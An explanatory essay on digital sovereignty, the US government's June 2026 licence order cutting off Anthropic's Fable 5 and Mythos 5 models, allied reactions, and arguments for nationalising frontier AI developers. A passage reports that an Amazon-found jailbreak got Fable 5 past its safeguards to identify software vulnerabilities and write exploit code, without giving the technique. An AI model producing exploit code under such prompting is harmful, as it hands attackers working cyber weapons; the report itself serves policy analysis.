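# Digital sovereignty and the nationalisation of frontier AI developers: the case for it, the authoritarian risks, and Europe's response

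## What do digital sovereignty and nationalisation mean when applied to AI?

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to decide who builds, runs and governs the digital technology it depends on, and how. Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership, or a controlling share of it, to the state. They are both relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a few companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the two governments can decide who uses them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call these two countries "producer states" and all others "dependent states". A producer state can consider nationalising a frontier developer (a company or laboratory that trains frontier models), but most dependent states have none to nationalise and worry instead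 that a foreign government or company will cut off their access.

### How a frontier model gets made and reaches its users

Production starts with specialised chips. The US company Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. It outsources their manufacture to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute. China's Huawei also designs AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

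Data-centre operators then wire the chips together, because chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly. Woodward and Rogoyski treat a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit at the frontier in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid.

During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its output. For practical purposes, the trained weights are the model. They form a very large file that anyone who has it can copy, alter or run. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training happens once per model, whereas inference uses compute for every request, and Stanford HAI notes that the energy spent on inference can overtake the energy spent on training within months.

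Users reach a model in one of two ways. Usually they send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the weights never leave those servers. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers offered 45 in this way, through an interface for other software (an API). The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about 35 of them just to hold the weights.

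| Layer | What control of it gives a state | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A say in who can build large data centres at all | Nvidia for most designs, TSMC for nearly all manufacture |
| Data centres | Power to allot compute or refuse it | Mostly US companies |
| Training | A say in what goes into a model and whether anyone builds it | Developers in the US (50 notable models in 2025) and China (30), by Stanford HAI's count |
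| Weights | Ability to run and change a model without asking | The developer, or anyone at all if the model is open-weight |
| Inference | Power to keep a service running or stop it, and possibly to see what users send | Whoever runs the servers |
| Access | Choice of who may use the model | The developer, within limits that its home government sets |

The data-centre row is more complicated than it looks, because a data centre has both a location and an owner. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects from a Washington think tank, places 90% of frontier compute in the United States and China. That figure comes from Epoch AI's data for May 2025, which put about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead. It estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft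 and Oracle) owned over 70% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and whatever Chinese firms rent abroad. The two sets of figures use different data and dates, so the gap between 15% and 5% does not show that China's share fell. The distinction matters to governments because a data centre in Frankfurt is subject to German law, but if its owner is American, the US government has some power over it too.

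Ownership of compute also matters when considering whether to nationalise a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, rent almost all their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. A government that bought either one would get the model weights, the rental contracts and any staff who stayed, but little of the hardware.

### An elastic term

In the sixteenth century, the French philosopher Jean Bodin used "sovereignty" to mean a ruler's authority to make final decisions. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, divide the modern concept into external sovereignty, a state's independence from other states, and internal sovereignty, its supreme power within its own territory. In the 1990s many people expected the internet to erode both. Pohle and Thiel trace the idea's return partly to the growth of technology companies so powerful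 that they look "quasi-sovereign", and partly to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance by US intelligence agencies and their allies.

Pohle and Thiel find that people claim digital sovereignty for different parties: the state, which should control its own infrastructure; the national economy, which should not depend on foreign suppliers; and individuals, who should understand and control the technology they use. The policies proposed under this label therefore vary widely. Deutsche Telekom once proposed keeping data traffic between European countries within Europe, but the idea failed for lack of political support. The German research ministry has funded projects that teach people to think critically about their own data. Pohle and Thiel conclude that digital sovereignty is now more a way of arguing for policies than a legal concept. *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty*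 adds that the term's vagueness is part of its appeal, because politicians of any party can read their own priorities into it.

Clifford Chance's *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026), a law firm's paper sympathetic to the big US cloud providers, rejects a version of digital sovereignty in which Europe uses only European technology. It recommends varying degrees of control through contracts that commit the provider to fighting foreign government orders, data centres on European soil, and encryption keys held by the customer. These measures protect data, but they do less to keep services running, because a provider that challenges an order in court may lose.

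The most important difference in meaning is whether digital sovereignty concerns only foreign suppliers or also the state's authority over information inside its borders, including what its own citizens read and publish. China was the first country to develop a doctrine of the broader kind, mostly under the name "cyber sovereignty", and Russia later adapted it. Pohle and Thiel explain it as a response to networked communication, which both governments saw as a threat to their political systems.

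In Europe, digital sovereignty usually means a capacity to act. The EU Member States' *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) defines it as the ability of the EU and its members "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions", and expressly rules out isolation and protectionism. A note from the Council of the EU (2025) extends the idea to individuals and businesses, who should be able to make decisions about digital systems "without undue reliance on external actors". All the member states adopted the declaration, but Verfassungsblog's *EU’s Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025) points out that it is a political commitment and does not explicitly recognise how central fundamental rights are to the project.

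The two senses can overlap. A rule that keeps data inside the country hinders foreign spies but also helps the local police, and Pohle and Thiel suspect that governments often want the second effect while advertising the first. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues likewise warn in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) that AI systems a state builds for its independence can become tools of "digital authoritarianism" at home.

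Definitions of AI sovereignty have the same ambiguity. Stanford HAI describes it as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI within its jurisdiction, and looks for it in infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring two fractions: the share of a nation's AI compute that comes from its own sources, and the share of the frontier models available to it that it built itself. They compare this to air power, where a country that buys its fighter jets abroad always relies on the seller. A country that rents everything scores zero on their measure, however good its AI services are, but might do fairly well on Stanford HAI's definition if it has several suppliers to choose from and the legal power to set terms for them. Stanford HAI's definition is closer to what most governments can hope to achieve. Tanner and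 colleagues judge independence across all the layers to be infeasible for almost any country, and CNAS points out that even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas.

### What governments want from it

Security of supply became the most pressing aim after the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models (the June 2026 directive). But governments had been funding sovereign AI well before that. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reported nearly 130 government-backed projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from about 40 in 2024. The aims it listed include escaping dependence on a single supplier and preserving national languages. CNAS had counted 184 projects by June, about 59% of them for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data.

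Legal control over data is an older concern. European governments worry about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from companies subject to US jurisdiction, wherever the data is stored. Abu Dhabi has put $3.54 billion into a cloud service meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. Oracle, an American company, operates the service, which runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The project may well keep the data in the emirate while doing little for security of supply.

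South Korea's A.X K1 involves a similar trade-off. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the model from scratch, with government funding, to handle Korean language and culture better than foreign models do, and released the weights for anyone to use. Training used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Nobody can take the finished model away from Korea, but training a successor will require chips again. Such dependence on foreign suppliers is common in the CNAS index, where more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner and four-fifths of those involve a US company. CNAS argues that replacing an American cloud service with a national data centre moves the dependence from one layer to another.

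The remaining aims are economic value and defence. Governments want AI investment, jobs and profits at home, and they want their armed forces and intelligence services to have advanced models that nobody can withdraw in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski take the defence argument furthest. They argue that attackers can get strong models whatever the law says, by downloading open weights or abusing ordinary commercial accounts, so a country that loses lawful access faces AI-enabled attacks without comparable models for its defence. They recommend that states with little AI industry give up on *training* sovereignty, which costs billions of dollars or more each year, and aim for *inference* sovereignty, which means running open-weight or licensed models on domestic servers for government and critical infrastructure. This costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

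### Degrees of state control

A producer state has other choices, because the developers are subject to its law. The lightest form of control is a duty to report, which leaves decisions to the company but gives the state more information about them. California's SB 53, a state law from September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes comparable duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", its term for models that can perform many tasks.

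A licensing requirement means a company needs government permission to do certain things with its product. Officials can refuse that permission, but they cannot tell the company what to build. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, setting the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but the underlying export law stayed in force and was the legal basis for the June 2026 directive.

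Priority access goes a step further by having the state served before other customers. The main US instrument would be the Defense Production Act, though there is some disagreement about how strong it is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reads it as mostly a power to have government orders filled first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Act also lets the government control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities, and argues that using this power could come close to nationalisation in practice without a change of ownership. Reporting duties, licences, export rules and contracts can add up in a similar way while a company stays privately owned, and this growing state control is called soft nationalisation.

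The next step is a public equity stake, meaning shares that the state holds in a private company. Shares without votes give the treasury part of the profits but no say in the business, while a majority of the votes gives the state control of the board. The last step is full ownership. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names nationalisation as one route to a single national AI project in the United States, alongside a separate government project and a public-private partnership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* considers a partnership more likely, arguing that Washington has had little interest in large nationalisations for decades and would want companies that cooperate willingly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes nuclear technology as a precedent. The US government controlled that technology from the start, whereas AI grew up in private companies, but the paper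 expects AI to end up the same way, with the state controlling its strategic uses without owning the science behind them.

### Ownership, control and access

Ownership, control and access do not always go together, so a state that owns more of a developer does not necessarily have more power over it. A state with a tenth of a developer's shares but no voting rights is a part-owner without any control. The Commerce Department did not need shares in Anthropic to decide, in June 2026, which foreigners could use its models. A ministry in Nairobi or Lisbon that pays monthly for an American model has access, possibly to the best model in the world, but neither ownership nor control.

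In Pohle and Thiel's terms, nationalisation is mainly a matter of internal sovereignty, between a government and a company on its own territory, while the European debate is mainly about external sovereignty. If Washington bought a frontier developer, it would gain considerable control over that company, but a ministry in Lisbon that used the company's models would still have access only as long as the US government allowed it. Downloaded weights are the exception, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own servers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with enough hardware to run them. This secures the current version of a model but gives no claim to the next one, which the developer or its government may withhold.

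## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and repair weaknesses in important software. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and within hours both were unavailable to everyone, including Americans.

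### From release to return

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Trump administration, and officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A senior White House official quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

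The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including its own employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle would still have had access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide and left its older ones running.

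Published accounts disagree about when access came back. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported a return on 18 June but later corrected this, since both models were still offline on 22 June. The first change came on 26 June, when a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June. The two dates probably refer to different events. The government gave its approval on 26 June, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that it had restored the service to a set of US organisations. Lutnick also withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and ordinary customers went without Fable 5 for 19.

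In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its compute for government testing and research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

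### An export that never left the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology for national security reasons. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules and normally publishes a list of controlled items. BIS can act faster by confidentially notifying one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

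The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was based on the Act's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It applied to foreigners inside the United States under the doctrine of "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country.

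The nearest precedent was the Biden administration's January 2025 control on model weights, part of the AI diffusion rule, which also capped chip exports by country. The control did not cover open-weight models, because a file that anyone may already have downloaded cannot be contained. When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a rescission, while the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, BIS was not enforcing any control on model weights when Fable 5 came out.

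Thirteen months later the same administration went further than the diffusion rule it had dropped. That rule concerned model weights, and a customer in Paris using Fable 5 over the internet never receives the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS did not yet have that power.

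The Commerce Department could reply that access may leak some of the technology, because a rival laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the controlled source code from it. By the essay's reasoning, the risk of distillation should not turn a chat with Fable 5 into an export.

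Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He reasons that the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument fits individual answers better than the order Commerce issued, which named the two models as a whole. It also does little to justify the order's worldwide scope. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian bank, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

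Four House members, two from each party, raised similar doubts with Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other public models had the same capability (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which ended the restriction but left its legality unsettled.

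### How allied governments took it

The European Commission's response was restrained. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures to address them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The timing was awkward for Brussels, which had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supplies.

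National politicians were blunter. In France, the far-right leader Jordan Bardella and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe both treated the order as proof that a country without its own models depends on other powers' choices, and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony. In Britain, Al Carns, who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, said that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. The model had been on sale for three days, so any pilots were very new. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports an argument from Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, that access to the most capable models has become a question of national security because they are now used in drones and cyber defence.

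Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify. He tied this to a wider effort to reduce Canada's reliance on the United States, which buys more than 70% of Canadian exports (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

The cutoff came days before a summit in Evian, France, of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he pleaded with the United States not to keep the technology to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they cut off customers at will. On 17 June the leaders had lunch with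 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Macron explored letting "trusted partners" abroad use the restricted models. The summit's results were modest. Macron announced a platform on which democracies would define common standards, and the G7 planned a ministerial meeting in September to work out what it would do.

### A switch aimed at allies, or a clumsy recall?

Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch", a phrase that reflects an older argument about economic networks. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that these networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Many liberal scholars had expected global trade and communication to make states depend on one another too evenly for any of them to exploit the connection. A state can use a hub as a weapon, they say, if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority.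 It can then watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their two main cases are the internet and financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange international transfers. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both obtain information and cut other states out. On the internet, Washington could require American companies to hand over information, but it had no institution through which to demand that they cut other states out of the network.

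On Farrell and Newman's account, the June 2026 directive looks like an attempt to create the missing institution. Anthropic is a hub under American jurisdiction, and the Commerce Department found a procedure for closing it to foreign users in an evening. The dispute over deemed exports and remote access is then about whether their second condition, that the state has the institutions to control the hub, holds for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producer state can withdraw in days, even from allies.

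The theory explains how the United States was able to cut off access better than it explains why it did so. Weaponising a network means using it to coerce somebody, and there is no public sign that the United States asked France, the United Kingdom or Canada for anything in return for restoring access. The chokepoint was also incomplete, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese open-weight models were still available. Other suppliers quickly tried to benefit. Lawfare noted that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

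Christakis instead argues in *The Anthropic episode* that officials wanted an unsafe product off the market and used the only legal tool within reach. They reportedly first asked Anthropic to pull the models for all users. No American agency can recall AI software the way regulators recall medicines. The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting things made and delivered, and emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Export law was ready to use, but it separates foreigners from Americans, as it did in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it at home. Christakis still considers nationality a poor safety filter, since it shut out French hospital defenders but not American criminals.

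The episode's end fits this explanation, because the government lifted the controls once it was satisfied that Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. It is much more doubtful that the jailbreak justified them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down, reported that all the models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists also wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

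The administration was possibly also punishing a company it disliked. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Yet on 26 June another American developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. This suggests officials were worried about more than one company, even if hostility made them quicker to act against Anthropic.

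None of these motives requires a plan to disarm Europe, and Christakis is right to reject that idea, judging by the 12 June order, which took the models away from Americans too. The exemption of 26 June fits his account less well, because by then officials were choosing who could have Mythos 5 back, and they started with American organisations. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for Glasswing's international partners, so allies could wait longer than Americans even if the order was not aimed at them.

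## Why do some people want governments to take over frontier AI developers?

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market without owning any shares in the company. People who want it to go further and nationalise frontier AI developers usually think that the technology is too dangerous for private companies to control, that those who make decisions about it should be accountable to voters, that the public deserves part of the gains, or that the state should take over developers that investors abandon.

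Supporters also mean different things by a takeover. Some want a single national project, in which the government directs the building of the most advanced systems and puts the leading developers under one command. Others want the state to own some of the stock in several companies that continue to compete. Both are called nationalisation, but the single project appeals mostly to people worried about security, while part-ownership appeals mostly to people worried about democracy and money.

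### A weapon in private hands

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential early version of the security argument in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that a chief executive in control of such a system could overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the company's staff, because AI would already do most of their work. Governments have terrible weapons too, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept them in check. AI companies have few comparable checks, and in his view their special governance structures collapsed the first time anybody tested them.

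He also doubts that a private company can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its weights. That would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure facilities and physical defence of the data centres, and only a government can provide some of these measures. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer already. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work.

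Regulation might deal with some of this, but Aschenbrenner thinks it would be too slow. For example, safety tests of a new system might look ambiguous and its developers might want to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He compares such decisions to fighting a war, and thinks safety standards that take years to pass through a bureaucracy would be little help. He is confident that a start-up would decide worse than a government, but not that a government would decide well.

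Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing journalist who covers national security, reaches a similar conclusion in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and draws much of his evidence from the companies. Anthropic is promoting a draft bill under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this threshold as permission for smaller disasters, which is a harsh reading of a rule about when the government must step in. His stronger example is that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman reports a suspicion that such forecasts are advertising for the companies' stock-market listings. He argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building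 something lethal or committing fraud, and that in either case they should not be left in charge.

In 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos too good at hacking to sell to everyone. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a developer which withholds a model for this reason has conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Anthropic's decision and the jailbreak of Fable 5 are good evidence that frontier models need some outside control. Aschenbrenner's stronger premise, that superintelligence will decide wars, is still a forecast.

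None of this clearly requires ownership. The state can buy access to the best models for its own defence, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Officials who want a say in which models go on sale can require a licence, as they did in June. They can also make better protection of weights a condition of government contracts. Speed is the hardest problem to solve from outside the company, because somebody must be able to stop a training run the same night. But a contract or a law can grant the authority to give that order without a transfer of shares.

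Aschenbrenner says his project need not look like "literal nationalization" and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud companies. Once the dangerous period was over, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing built bombers for the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner. He points out that his plan gives private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of this kind, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. He describes his main claim as a prediction that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anybody likes it.

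Supporters of full government ownership can reply that private owners will resist government control. Competition pushes companies to race, and a contractor still has to consider its shareholders. A contractor can also refuse to work with the government. Early in 2026 Anthropic turned down a Pentagon agreement that did not explicitly prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours, so it still had a frontier model. A refusal would matter far more if it came from a developer well ahead of all the others in a technology that could decide a war.

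Some people accept much of the security argument for a national AI project but still oppose one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* grants that a US national project would make it easier to impose safeguards and would limit the spread of dangerous models. But it argues that other countries would see the project as a weapons programme and respond with an arms race or sabotage, and it favours an internationally agreed halt instead. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* objects on free-market grounds that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago and that central control would keep the next ones from appearing. This objection applies to strict licensing as much as to state ownership.

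### A say for voters

The democratic argument for nationalisation applies whether or not AI becomes a weapon. Its premises are that a few companies are making decisions that will change everyone's work and public life, that people should have a say in decisions this important, and that neither the market nor existing law gives them one. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, point out that voters do not elect OpenAI's board. Nor can voters decide whether a model should favour engagement over accuracy, or whether the next data centres should run on gas or wind.

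Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he thought it unlikely (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said he was surprised that critics trusted unelected technology executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters. He was defending OpenAI's unpopular Pentagon contract at the time, so he had an interest in arguing for deference to elected leaders.

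Senator Bernie Sanders proposes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the largest developers give the public a say by handing over half their stock to a public fund, along with votes and equal representation on their boards. This would stop just short of outright control, because the government could block a decision but not impose one alone. Wilkins and Tucker argue that directors can steer a company faster and in more detail than an outside regulator can. Their example is US Steel, where the Trump administration gained partial control and within months forced the company to reopen a plant in Illinois.

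That example may support their case less than they want. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) describes the government's interest in US Steel as a "golden share", which gives its holder special rights over certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. He thinks the main value of the Sanders approach lies in regulatory control, so he recommends a golden share in the leading AI companies. He also suggests treating them as public utilities, as American reformers did with railways and power companies from the late nineteenth century onwards. Officials controlled those companies' prices and supervised them continuously, often without the state owning them. If voters only need a veto over dangerous or exploitative decisions, either method could provide it without the state owning half the stock.

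Owning the stock may even make the state worse at protecting the public interest. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that a government that profits when AI companies grow has a reason to relax rules, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, and encourage AI where it does not belong. They cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund with large holdings in oil companies, and say that the fund's dependence on them has held the government back on climate policy. Wilkins and Tucker cite the same fund as a success. It votes its shares to restrain executive pay, and the government has told it to push all its companies towards net-zero emissions by 2050. Neither argument is conclusive, because the instruction does not prove that companies changed course, and a government that depends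 on oil revenue would have the same incentive to weaken climate policy if it only taxed the companies.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier want governments to build an "AI public option", meaning public models that compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a model that Swiss researchers built on public supercomputers. The researchers disclose more about its training than the developers of the leading commercial models do about theirs, but Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with those models on performance. That limits the pressure it can put on OpenAI or Anthropic, at least among customers who want the most capable system.

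Supporters of public shares in AI companies doubt that ordinary law will be enough. Senator Sanders complains that Congress has not passed a significant law on AI's effects. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the stock tax behind his bill, argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the bill is a chance to get the public a voice in the companies before a worse arrangement takes hold. They fear that President Trump and the companies will privately agree on voluntary, non-voting stakes, which would give the public money but no say. But the bill also has to pass Congress, which seems unlikely to take half of several very valuable companies when it cannot agree on safety rules, unless shares appeal to politicians whom regulation does not.

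Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues from the left that state control does not guarantee democratic control, noting that Trump too has favoured a large public stake. It would give decisions to the people AI affects most, starting with workers, rather than to elected officials. It also reports Cecilia Rikap's objection that an American takeover would fall into a "nationalist trap", because people all over the world supplied the data for these models. A democratic argument based on how many people AI affects is hard to limit to Americans, yet American public ownership would give foreign users no vote.

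### A share of the gains

The distributive argument is that the public should share in the wealth from AI, and its supporters come from a wide range of politics. Senator Sanders argues that the public should get a share because developers trained their models on books, art, journalism and code that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He compares this to Norway and Alaska, which put oil revenue into public funds. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has also called for the government to take 50% of the companies' equity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with a stake in AI, though not on Sanders's terms. David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government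 equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026).

A second version of the argument is about job losses. If AI replaces a large part of the workforce, income moves from wages to profits, and governments that rely on taxing wages lose revenue just as more people need help. Several AI executives predict something close to this. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if these executives are right, they have little reason to call partial nationalisation unfair. This is a good reply to the executives, but it does not show that public shareholdings are the best way to support people who lose their jobs.

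Taxes could instead raise money without making the government a shareholder. Nathan Sanders and Schneier favour taxing the energy that data centres use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, and mention a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the government to receive stock because it captures the rising share value that makes AI founders and investors rich. A tax on profits might collect nothing for years. Fortune (2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that project a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and puts xAI's operating loss for 2025 at $6.4 billion on $3.2 billion of revenue. Companies would owe a tax on energy or tokens even if they made no profit.

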